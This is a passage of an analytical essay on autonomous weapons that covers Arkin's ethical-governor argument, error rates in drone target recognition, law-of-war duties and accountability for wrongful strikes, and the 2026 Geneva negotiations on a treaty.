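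2. Fear, anger, exhaustion and the wish for revenge cause many of these violations. People under stress also tend to see what they expect to see.
3. A machine has no such emotions and does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is more certain, even if the enemy destroys it meanwhile.
4. Engineers can write legal limits into software that checks each proposed attack and blocks any that break them. Arkin calls this component an ethical governor.
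5. In some narrow tasks, machines could therefore kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, and armies would then have a moral reason to use them.

The third step is the strongest. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 fired because they thought a missile was about to hit them. If nobody had been at the battery, its commanders could have ordered it to wait and would have risked only equipment.

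But a machine that can risk waiting will do so only if its users want it to. The Bakhmut drones were expendable, and by Kokhanovskyy's account their users set them to kill everything they saw. A small drone's battery also lasts only minutes, which gives its users a reason to have it strike something before the power runs out. Armies may well use the advantage Arkin describes to make more attacks rather than to take more care.

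The fourth step has a different weakness because an ethical governor can block an attack on an ambulance only if other software has recognised the ambulance. The Patriot's computer also had no emotions, but it still misidentified the Tornado as a missile. Programming a rule against attacking civilians is much easier than identifying civilians in a blurred image.

Arkin has never claimed that existing weapons meet this standard. He has supported a moratorium on using them until they do, and expects them to work alongside soldiers in limited roles. The two attacks don't refute his claim about what such weapons could do, since no public evidence suggests that either drone carried anything like an ethical governor. They don't support it either, because only a comparison with people doing the same job could establish it.

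### What a fair comparison would need

Drones that choose their own targets should be compared with whatever an army would otherwise use, such as artillery or a piloted drone under the same jamming. The comparison has to count human mistakes as carefully as machine ones. Censor.NET's *Russian anti-aircraft drone accidentally shot down its own "Molniya"* describes footage of one human mistake, in which a Russian operator flew an interceptor into another Russian drone. Neither this video nor one crash in Zaporizhzhia is enough to establish an error rate.

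It also has to count the harmless people and objects that a drone saw and left alone. Without that number, nobody can tell a careful drone from one that happened to meet only enemies. Even if all three recorded hits at Bakhmut were on lawful targets, that would not rule out a high error rate, because a drone that got six strikes in ten wrong would still get three right in a row about 6 per cent of the time.

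It takes many trials to show that a drone rarely strikes harmless objects. If a drone encounters 150 harmless objects in realistic, independent trials and strikes none, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that it strikes fewer than 2 per cent of such objects. To show a rate below 0.1 per cent with the same confidence, they would need about 3,000 encounters without a strike.

Judging whether a drone chose correctly also requires knowing what it hit. Russian soldiers have used civilian vehicles and worn civilian clothes, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War*, so even an inspector who examines a burnt-out van may not know whether the attack was a mistake. Test results can also become outdated, because recognition software needs continual new data as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military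 Domain* (2026) warns that armies are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it, and that AI systems are hard to test with traditional methods.

An army could first compare its pilots with its software without killing anyone, by giving both the same recorded flights and noting what each would strike. The pilots would need to be as tired and hurried as they are at the front. Otherwise they would probably do better than in combat, and the test would hide the weaknesses that Arkin's argument depends on.

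### One drone in two places

A drone's error rate varies from place to place, even when it has been measured well. As an invented example, suppose an area contains 5 real targets, such as army lorries, and 200 harmless objects that look similar, such as farm lorries. The drones detect and strike 90 per cent of the real targets and 2 per cent of the harmless objects, and there are enough drones to attack everything the software picks.

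On average, the drones hit 4.5 of the 5 real targets (5 × 0.9) and 4 of the 200 harmless objects (200 × 0.02). About 47 per cent of the strikes are therefore wrong (4 / (4 + 4.5)). As with Patriot's false alarms, the share is high despite an error rate of only 2 per cent because harmless objects far outnumber real targets.

| Similar-looking harmless objects | Correct strikes | Wrong strikes | Share of strikes that are wrong |
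|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 8% |
| 200 | 4.5 | 4 | 47% |
| 2,000 | 4.5 | 40 | 90% |

Searching an emptier place, as in the first row rather than the second, lowers the share of wrong strikes as much as making the software ten times less likely to strike a harmless object, and it may be much easier. A commander could also start by setting a limit on wrong strikes. If no more than one strike in twenty may be wrong, this drone can search only where there are at most about 12 similar-looking harmless objects for every 5 targets.

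Designers can make the software more cautious, but it will then miss more real targets. Suppose a stricter setting cuts wrong strikes to 0.5 per cent of harmless objects but detects only 60 per cent of real targets. In a search with five targets among 200 harmless objects, the drones would make an average of 3 correct strikes and 1 wrong one, so a quarter of their strikes would be mistakes. An average of two targets would escape per search, up from 0.5 before.

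The share of wrong strikes also rises as an attack succeeds. If the first drones destroy four of the five targets and the commander sends more to find the last one, there are nearly as many harmless objects as before but only one target. At the original setting, about four in five of the new drones' strikes would be wrong, so the success of the first search is a poor reason to repeat it.

A drone set to attack everything it sees, as Kokhanovskyy described, is the extreme case. It does not distinguish targets from harmless objects, so its share of wrong strikes depends only on who is in the area. That share is zero if everyone there is an enemy soldier who may lawfully be attacked, but if one person in six is a medic, a prisoner or a returning villager, about one strike in six will hit someone who should have been spared.

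## What the law of war requires, and who answers for a wrong attack

A commander who sends a drone to kill everyone in an area, knowing that some of them are medics, prisoners or villagers, breaks the law of war. The law is less clear when the drone is supposed to distinguish these people from enemy soldiers but sometimes fails. Lawyers disagree about what people must check before they launch such a weapon, and about who is to blame if it hits the wrong person.

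Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States is not, but it accepts many of the same duties as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and regard it as law.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A military radar nearly always qualifies, whereas a petrol station usually doesn't but might if an army were refuelling there. The rule also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective. The ICRC gives the example of activating an autonomous weapon against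 troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it.

Proportionality protects civilians near a lawful target. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to them is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage the attacker anticipates. The comparison depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, not on the harm that actually results. The treaty gives no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

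Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to comply with the other two rules. Article 57 sets them out, roughly as follows:

1. Take constant care to spare civilians during the whole operation.
2. Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.
3. Choose weapons and methods that avoid harm to civilians, or at least minimise it.
4. Do not launch an attack if the expected harm is excessive.
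5. Cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive.
6. Warn civilians who may be affected, if circumstances permit.
7. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, attack the one that endangers civilians least.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones such as the danger to troops sent to take a closer look. A commander who makes every feasible check has therefore met the duty to verify, even if the attack hits a bus. Firing on mere suspicion breaches that duty, even if the target turns out to be a tank.

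The third duty can matter as much as the second. On 19 August 2023 a Russian cruise missile struck a theatre in Chernihiv that was hosting an exhibition of defence technology. Ottinetti, Morhoieva and colleagues (2026), writing for two human rights groups, found that the missile's fuse made it explode above the building. The fragments spread across the square outside, where all seven of the dead were. The choice of fuse made the attack more dangerous to passers-by and less effective against anyone inside. Someone made that choice before launch, and checking the address more carefully would not have corrected it.

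### Who must verify the target, and when

A person who picks a radar truck on live video can verify it, look for civilians and decide to attack within the same minute. If a commander sends a drone to search a valley for such trucks, nobody has found one when the drone takes off. The dispute is over whether choosing the weapon, place and time carefully enough lets people verify a target they have not seen.

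Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides verification into four parts:

1. Gather information about the object and its surroundings.
2. Assess how reliable the information is.
3. Decide whether an object of this kind is legally a military objective.
4. Confirm that the object about to be hit is the one that all this applies to.

In a planned air strike, headquarters may do the first three parts days or weeks ahead, and the crew does the fourth just before firing. With the Harpy anti-radar drone, users settle the third part before launch, when they load the radar signals, and leave the fourth and some of the first two to the drone.

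Sari contrasts this with an Israeli guided bomb, the SPICE-250, which can learn what a type of target looks like and recognise it with a camera. In a hypothetical use, the weapon searches an area for several types of vehicle, ranks the ones it finds and picks among them. Much more of the verification then depends on software, because a shape that resembles a gun barrel is only a clue that an object is a target, whereas a hostile radar signal is what makes it one.

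According to Sari, the duty applies to the specific object under attack, not to its type. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the vehicle ahead is a rocket launcher and not a lorry. International judges took a similar approach when a Yugoslav commander stood trial for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town. The defence's assertion that enemy forces might have been somewhere inside the walls was not enough. The court looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none.

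If Sari is right, nobody can finish verifying a target before activating a weapon that will find its own. The ICRC takes the opposite view and wants users to be satisfied, before activation, that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. Users can be sure of that only if few things can happen during that time, which explains the limits the ICRC proposes.

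The ICRC says that only people may judge whether an attack is lawful. Sari argues that this makes every weapon that selects its own targets illegal if part of that judgement has to wait until the drone finds something, when no person is involved any longer. Some scholars accept this result, but the ICRC and most governments do not, so Sari concludes that software may carry out part of the duty to judge, provided it does so well enough.

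The argument is limited because people can sometimes check everything a weapon might hit. If a fenced depot contains nine enemy rocket launchers and nothing else, and a surveillance drone is watching the gate, people have already verified whichever launcher an attack drone picks. Sari could answer that this weapon isn't autonomous, because the UN experts' draft text excludes cases in which planners determine a "specific target or group of targets". Either way, people can verify the targets in advance at the depot, but not in an open valley, where a lorry that nobody has checked can drive in after launch.

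### How long a check remains good

Ottinetti and colleagues describe what can happen when a check goes out of date. On 27 June 2023 a Russian cruise missile hit a pizza restaurant in Kramatorsk, in eastern Ukraine, and killed 13 people, two of them active servicemen. An informant's last known observation of the restaurant was more than two hours before the strike. The missile flew for an estimated 9 to 15 minutes, and nobody could recall it during that time. The group Truth Hounds judged the strike a war crime.

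People, not software, chose the restaurant, and the missile was precise. The problem was that they attacked a temporary gathering using old information and a weapon they could not call back. Ottinetti and colleagues recommend verifying the target again whenever there is a meaningful delay between identifying it, authorising the launch and hitting it. A drone that searches for two hours creates a similar delay unless its software can detect what has changed. Carey's proposed map of timed permissions would shorten the delay but not remove it.

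In Sari's view, commanders must still do everything feasible to verify a target. This normally means asking a person if that is feasible and the person can verify the target more reliably than the software. Sari would let software do all the verification only where it is reliable enough and the military disadvantage of waiting for a person would far outweigh the civilian harm that waiting would prevent.

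However, an army should not be able to create this excuse for itself. A drone built with no antenna cannot contact a person during the flight. But if the army also had a fibre-optic drone that could reach the same target, it could have used that drone and had a person check the target. Article 57 also covers this choice of weapon.

Armies also disagree about how certain an attacker must be. By Sari's account, Norway's manual requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief that rests on more than speculation. Sari thinks no fixed threshold is right, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and on the harm a mistake would do. A pilot can apply a phrase such as "reasonable certainty" case by case, but somebody has to give a drone's software a number. If that number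 were 51 per cent, and the software's estimates were accurate, nearly half of the strikes that just met the threshold would be mistakes.

Proportionality is harder still to settle in advance, because the expected harm depends on what is near the target. Sari sees three solutions. The drone can send its sensor data to a person, which takes time and needs a communications link. It can assess proportionality itself, which current software cannot do well. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects something civilian nearby. The third is the easiest to build and the safest, but it would rule out many attacks, because even ground with no civilians on it often has a barn, a power line or a civilian car.

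### Whether the existing law is enough

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, wrote *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) in response to a Human Rights Watch report that had called for a ban on autonomous weapons. His main complaint was that the report confused weapons that are unlawful in themselves with unlawful uses of lawful weapons. A rifle, for example, is a lawful weapon even though a soldier could use it to shoot a prisoner.

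On this view, a drone that cannot tell civilians from soldiers may still be lawful in a desert or at sea, where there are no civilians, but a commander who sends it into a city breaks the existing rules. Those rules also forbid using the drone if another available weapon would achieve the same result with less harm to civilians. The people who program and launch the drone remain responsible for what they do with it, even though none of them controls the individual strike.

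León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, replies that these rules treat each attack as the result of a separate human decision. In a swarm, what gets hit may depend on signals passing between many sensors and aircraft, so there may be no single decision to examine. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that people now leave so much of their thinking to machines that the soldier who makes a deliberate choice is becoming a legal fiction.

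The reply is weaker against the rules on how to attack than against the rules on whom to punish. Somebody still decides to launch a swarm, and Article 57 applies to all "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so it doesn't depend on one person making one choice. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also goes too far in suggesting that the law requires a weapon's choices to be fully predictable. Commanders may send a platoon into battle even though nobody can fully predict what it will do. But to convict somebody, a court has to establish what that person knew and intended, which is much harder when dozens of people and several programs each contributed a little.

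### What counts as one attack

Much of this dispute depends on how "attack" is defined. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which does not settle when an attack begins or whether a drone that can strike several times makes one attack or many. The main interpretations lead to different duties.

| What counts as the attack | When people must verify | What follows for a drone searching for radars |
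|---|---|---|
| The whole flight, from activation | Before activation | The commander may weigh all the expected harm against all the expected advantage |
| Each strike, beginning at activation | Before activation, for every possible strike | Each strike has to be lawful on its own, so the limits must be tight |
| Each strike, beginning when the software selects a target | After the selection | The software must verify, or contact someone who can; if only people may verify, a drone out of contact cannot attack |

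The ICRC holds the second view. It points to the rules on landmines, which apply some of an attacker's duties when soldiers lay the mine, not when someone steps on it. This reading makes it easier to hold people responsible, because a person starts every attack. It also requires commanders to foresee a lot.

Whether a group of strikes counts as one attack or several can decide whether it is proportionate. Suppose a commander sends drones to destroy five radars, one of which stands beside a block of flats, and expects six civilian deaths, all at the flats. If this is one attack, the six deaths are weighed against the advantage of destroying all five radars. If it is five attacks, four are expected to kill no civilians, and the six deaths in the other are weighed against the advantage of destroying one radar. Some governments insist on assessing military advantage from the attack as a whole.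 They must still take feasible precautions, which may include leaving out the radar beside the flats.

### Better sensors and stricter duties

New technology can also make a commander's duties more demanding. The Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025) argues this about uncrewed wingmen such as the Fury, which fly ahead of the crewed fighter, draw enemy fire and extend the range of its sensors. A pilot who is not dodging missiles has more time to examine the target, look for civilians and call off the attack.

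Article 57 requires attackers to do what is feasible, and they must act on the information reasonably available to them, so having more time and information makes their duties stricter. A pilot under fire who glances at a radar truck for five seconds may have a good excuse for missing the bus behind it. The same pilot has a much weaker excuse after watching the truck through a drone's camera for a minute from fifty kilometres away. The paper argues that people have fewer excuses for misjudgment when machines are the ones exposed to the chaos of combat.

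Drones also change the risk to the attacker. Commanders may count danger to their own people as a reason not to take a closer look. With an uncrewed aircraft, they risk only equipment, so sending it lower or making it circle again is more often feasible.

But a pilot with five drones may have received the image that showed the bus and never had a chance to look at it. It is then fairer to criticize those who assigned five drones to one pilot, because they too plan attacks and owe civilians constant care. The Lieber Institute article also warns that jamming or deception may corrupt the drones' data, and that investigators may then blame the pilot for not noticing.

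Governments have a separate duty before any attack. Article 36 of the same treaty, from which the campaign group takes its name, requires them to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. One check is enough for a shell that stays the same for thirty years, but a software update can change how an uncrewed wingman behaves. The paper therefore recommends new operational tests after every major update and another legal review when the training data changes.

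### The responsibility gap

Even with clear duties, there may be nobody to punish when a machine kills the wrong people. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument for this in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and considers who could be responsible:

1. The programmers are not, if they told the army about the machine's limits and the army chose to use it anyway. A machine that learns will also do things they neither intended nor foresaw. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
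2. The commander accepts responsibility for ordinary weapons that may go astray. But the more the machine chooses targets for reasons of its own, the less the commander's orders explain what it does, and the less fair it is to blame the commander.
3. The machine could be responsible only if people could punish it. Punishment involves suffering, and Sparrow finds it hard to imagine a machine that suffers in the right way.
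4. That leaves nobody. Since a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it, armies should not use such machines.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders do not fully control them, but who cannot bear full responsibility themselves.

One reply is that the second step of Sparrow's argument does not describe any drone now in use. A program that matches camera images to a propane tank has no reasons of its own, and testers can measure how often it errs, just as they can measure how often shells fall short. A commander who launches the drone anyway has chosen to take a known risk and can be held responsible for that choice. Sparrow's argument would then apply only to much more independent machines, and if those ever exist, it may be less obvious that they cannot bear responsibility themselves.

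Champagne and Tonkens suggest instead, in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), that a person of high enough rank could agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever the machine does. This ensures that there is somebody to punish, and it might make that person more careful. But an officer who did everything properly doesn't deserve blame just for having agreed to accept it, so the army would be punishing a scapegoat.

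Simpson and Müller argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that a death can look wrongful without anyone being to blame. Society could set a level of reliability that autonomous weapons must meet, as it does for other dangerous technology. If a weapon falls short, its makers or users are to blame. If it meets the standard and still kills someone by mistake, the death may be a tragedy that is nobody's fault. This seems right about accidents, which happen with every weapon. But this approach gives a great deal of power to whoever sets the standard, and the people under the drones would probably choose a stricter one than the army that launches them.

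### Crimes, commanders and states

Lawyers divide responsibility into types that require different proof, and a gap in one is not always a gap in the others.

The International Criminal Court tries individuals under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created it. Under Article 30, a person must normally have acted with intent and knowledge to be guilty. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have read this as excluding recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians. A commander who knew that a drone might well hit civilians, and sent it anyway, could therefore be guilty under the tribunal's standard but not under the International Criminal Court's.

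Castellanos-Jankiewicz concludes that a commander is unlikely to face prosecution if a drone kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching. That is probably true, but it is hard to see why anyone should go to prison for a death nobody could have foreseen. The troubling case is a commander who foresaw a serious possibility of such a death.

Command responsibility under Article 28 covers military commanders who knew or should have known that their forces were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to stop or report them. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent. But Article 28 applies only if the forces committed a crime, and a drone cannot commit one. If its crew lacked the necessary intent, there may have been no crime for the commander to prevent. Article 28 is therefore much less useful against officers who tolerate unreliable software than against officers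 who tolerate crews that hunt civilians.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if they exceed their orders. Establishing that responsibility requires proof that the state broke a rule, but not proof of any individual's intent. If its forces took every feasible precaution in an otherwise lawful attack, an accident may break no rule, and the victims may have no right to compensation under the law of war.

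### Who could answer for Zaporizhzhia

Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that the operators of the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July had chosen a particular petrol station as well as a category of target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz uses the same attack to argue that existing law fails, but that argument assumes the operators chose only a category, which would make it unclear who intended the deaths.

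A prosecutor may not need to prove that anyone intended the deaths. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack at a civilian object, and an attacker can commit this crime without hitting the object or killing anyone. If the petrol station was civilian and the people who chose it knew that, they committed the crime when they sent the drone, even though it hit a wall on the way and regardless of which tank its software would have selected.

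| Who | Possible liability | What someone would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| The crew | Directing an attack at a civilian object | The station was not a military objective, and the crew knew the facts that made it civilian |
| The officer who gave the order | Ordering that crime | The order, and what the officer knew about the station |
| A superior | Command responsibility | Crews under the superior's control were committing such crimes, and the superior knew or should have known and failed to act |
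| The software's developers | Deliberately helping to commit the crime | They knew what the crews intended and chose to contribute |
| Russia | Reparation for breaking the law of war | Its forces launched the drone, and the attack broke a rule |

If the station was supplying the army with fuel, however, it might have been a lawful target, and the case would then depend on proportionality. A prosecutor would have to show that the officer knew the harm to civilians would be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. The planned route, the number of people living along it and the results of earlier flights would all matter.

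Repeated flights show the weakness of Article 30. If each flight over the city has a 5 per cent chance of killing a civilian (an invented figure), an officer who orders one flight can say that it would probably kill no civilians. Over 60 independent flights, the chance that at least one kills a civilian is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. An officer who plans all 60 can be nearly certain of a civilian death without being close to certain that any particular flight will cause one. Whether that counts as knowledge may depend on whether a court treats the campaign as one attack or as 60.

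A series of attacks can also help to prove intent. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming autonomous drones at military recruitment centres and at pumps and propane tanks in petrol stations, though it is not clear why. The pattern makes it hard to call the choice of petrol stations an accident, but Russia could claim that it was trying to cut the army's fuel supply. A commission reporting to the UN Human Rights Council (2025) relied on a pattern when it found that Russian drone attacks on civilians in Kherson were systematic and organised, and concluded that the forces had followed a policy and committed murder as a crime against humanity.

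Nvidia, which made the computer found in similar drones, probably faces little legal risk. It told Kramer that it does not sell the model in Russia, though resellers can supply it there. Selling a consumer product to students and start-ups is far from knowingly helping with an attack. The International Criminal Court can try people but not companies. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants new rules that make companies liable for the autonomous weapons they build. Such rules would make more sense for the developers of the targeting software than for the maker of a computer that anyone can buy.

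### Gaps in the law and gaps in the evidence

In the petrol station case, the law already covers the most likely crime, and the main thing missing is proof. Investigators would need the order, the intelligence on the station and the results of earlier tests. All of this evidence is presumably in Russia, as are the suspects.

Drones with pilots often leave better evidence of intent. *Legal Assessment of an FPV Drone Attack* (Krikunenko, 2026) describes a market trader in Kherson whom a Russian drone chased in August. The man held up his vegetables to show the operator that he was a civilian, but the drone kept coming and exploded near him. He survived, and the video of the chase may help establish what the operator could see and when. In June, Ukraine's security service had already notified ten Russian drone operators in absentia that it suspected them of war crimes in Kherson.

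A drone that sends back no pictures leaves no such video. But its computer may contain a record, made before launch, of what people wanted it to attack, which a pilot's video does not. Ukrainian experts could reportedly read the code from Zaporizhzhia, but next time the Russians may encrypt it, or the explosion may destroy the computer.

Ottinetti and colleagues list other things worth preserving after a strike, including weapon fragments, security-camera footage, flight paths and intercepted messages. The Lieber Institute article recommends that uncrewed wingmen keep records that are hard to alter, showing the software version, what the sensors sent the pilot, any warnings and any human override. These records would help an air force that wants to investigate itself, but would do little for the families in Zaporizhzhia unless the attacker handed them over or the memory survived in the wreckage.

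Better records would not close the gaps in the law. An officer might write down that a drone had a one-in-five chance of hitting civilians, then launch it anyway. Even a complete record of that decision might not be enough to convict the officer if the International Criminal Court requires knowledge that the harm would happen, not just that it might.

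## Why governments have not agreed on a rule

A new treaty could close some of these gaps, and in November 2026 most of the governments meeting in Geneva wanted to start negotiating one. They failed partly because their procedure lets a single government block all the others. Governments also mean quite different things by human control over autonomous weapons, though nearly all of them claim to want it.

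### How one government can stop the rest

The talks take place under the 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Nearly all its restrictions on weapons are in five protocols, on subjects such as mines and blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the countries that accept it. To add a protocol on autonomous weapons, the 128 parties would have to agree to negotiate it and then agree on the text.

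The parties take both decisions by consensus, so a proposal passes only if nobody objects. Even if each of the 128 parties had only a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others, a proposal would pass about 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28). The parties have passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). They did agree on a protocol in 2003, but it mostly covers clearing munitions left after a war.

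Countries may block a protocol they are free not to join because treaties also affect countries outside them. Allies who have joined may refuse to help use the weapon, and a rule that enough countries follow can become customary law. Türkiye guarded against this in September by stating for the record that the experts' wording did not reflect settled customary law, according to the United Nations transcript. India warned the same month that governments should not stigmatise new technologies, according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

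### What the experts agreed and what they dropped

The expert group had 30 days of formal meetings over three years to write "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Its report of September 2026 contains the characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons given earlier, restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, and a statement that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

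An earlier draft by the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the CCW GGE on LAWS) used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the adopted report, users need "control and human judgment" to comply with the law, so "human" now describes the judgment but not the control. The change in order was probably deliberate, because the American delegation had refused the term "human control" in March and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Italy's delegate added that people may exercise both "directly or indirectly", which could include a commander who sets limits and never sees the target.

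Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists much of what was cut at the end, and delegates at the preparatory meeting named other cuts. The cuts would affect a drone searching for the mobile radar in the following ways.

| What the final report left out | What it could have required |
|---|---|
| Predictability and reliability | Evidence, before use, of how often the drone mistakes another truck for the radar |
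| Traceability and explainability | A way to establish afterwards why it attacked that truck |
| Human authorisation of major changes to the mission or target | A person's consent before the drone switches from radars to generators |
| Legal review after modification | A new check when an update lets the drone attack without approval |
| Design and development | Safeguards while engineers are still building the drone |

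The December 2025 draft would have restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, but the ICRC found that this limit had already been dropped from the July 2026 draft.

American and Russian diplomats made many of the late deletions in the last 15 hours of the talks, according to anonymous sources in a press report summarised in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026). Austria complained openly that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute". The United States said one gap remained because the group had too little time to agree on when to review modified weapons. France, which was open to treaty negotiations, also listed that subject as unfinished. But lack of time is a poor explanation for the removal of predictability and reliability, since Brazil pointed out that every previous version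 had included them.

### What the wording would mean for the radar

The report binds nobody. If governments turned it into a treaty unchanged, it would probably treat the six ways of attacking the radar like this:

| Arrangement | Autonomous weapon? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A person flies and fires | No, if the aircraft cannot attack by itself | Allowed |
| (b) A person picks this radar | No, because a person determined the target | Allowed |
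| (c) A person approves the machine's proposal | Unclear if someone can switch the approval step off | Allowed |
| (d) A person can veto | Yes | Allowed if the attack is lawful |
| (e) A person sets area, time and type of target | Yes | Allowed if the attack is lawful |
| (f) A person asks only for a result | Yes | Left open |

So the wording would not forbid any of the six arrangements outright. It would forbid some attacks, such as sending the drone in (e) to a town where it cannot tell the radar from a television van, but the law of war already forbids those. Arrangement (f) is the doubtful one, because it is hard to say what a commander who asked only for "safe passage" has controlled or judged. Türkiye has said it understands the text to permit autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. If a desired result counts as a mission parameter, even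 (f) might be permitted.

It is unclear whether the definition covers arrangement (c). The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, put on record that the definition depends on what a weapon "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. An aircraft that attacks only with human approval, but would attack by itself if someone changed a setting, seems to have that capability. However, the definition excludes targets that people have determined themselves, and approving a proposal might count as determining the target. The answer would decide whether a jet like the Fury falls under the treaty while its pilots still approve every shot.

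### Five days in November

Before the Review Conference, 50 states including Ireland, Brazil, France and Germany called for a strict negotiating mandate. An Irish-led plan proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), another summary of Guardian reporting.

Russia held up the agenda when the conference opened on Monday 16 November. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that the dispute was about the rights of observers. Once work began, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. Jurist cites a count by Stop Killer Robots of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. That count somewhat overstates support because it includes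 states that were only open to the idea, but 70 parties, or 55 per cent, had already endorsed negotiations in September.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in useful detail how the proposal shrank, though it clearly favours the treaty's supporters and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors.

| Time | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
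| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A plain protocol, then a partly binding instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
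| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions are gone |

By two in the morning the majority had already dropped the promise of a binding treaty. Russia still reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The conference ended just before five. Russia apparently forced the last changes, but the United States had also opposed a treaty mandate and, in Løvold's account, helped to weaken the text earlier.

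The parties agreed "to elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended this as a significant step forward. His claim has some merit, since the previous mandate covered only elements of an instrument. But any party can still block the text, its legal form or both, so supporters of a treaty have no assurance that two more years of drafting will produce one.

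They could have refused the compromise and left the group without a mandate. Panama had come close to suggesting this in September, when it doubted that repeating ten years of discussion was worth the cost and proposed limiting any repeat to five days of meetings.

### What the governments want

The United States argues that the law of war already requires human judgment where it matters, that commanders and operators remain responsible, and that fixed standards would hamper its forces against enemies who ignore them. Its best argument, already built into Directive 3000.09, is that no single level of control suits every weapon. That is true, but it is a better argument against a single threshold than against a treaty, which could set different limits for different targets and places, as the ICRC's proposals do. In September the American delegation asked for several more years of expert work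 and for countries to share voluntarily how they apply the law.

Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It claimed that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can reduce harm in war. It called human control important, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. A rule on those terms would be almost impossible to break, because each state would decide for itself what the rule required.

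China said less, but it supports developing rules within the convention and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. A Chinese proposal from 2022 shows how little such rules might cover. It described unacceptable autonomous weapons as having all five of these features: they are lethal, no human controls them at any stage, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they can learn to do more than people expect. Few armies would want such a weapon. A radar-hunting drone that its users can recall would not meet the description, because they can stop it after launch.

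Ukraine did not speak in that debate. It has a reason to support a rule, because a Russian autonomous drone has reportedly killed Ukrainian civilians, and a reason to oppose one, because its own army needs drones that work when their radio links are jammed. A treaty that required a working radio link for every strike would put Ukraine at a greater disadvantage than most of the treaty's supporters.

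Among those supporters, Austria wants legal clarity before dozens of national interpretations weaken the law. New Zealand argues that a binding instrument would be durable and set common standards. Ireland and Brazil rejected another round of mere discussion. The ICRC's delegate, whose organisation cannot vote, stressed that the group's old mandate was over.

Other governments fall in between. Norway wants a binding instrument but would combine it with guidelines. Singapore shares the aim but warned that a premature treaty would do little if the countries that build these weapons did not join.

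### One phrase, several kinds of weapon

"Meaningful human control" became popular partly because almost anyone could support it. Governments have since tried several other phrases, but each of these can also describe very different attacks.

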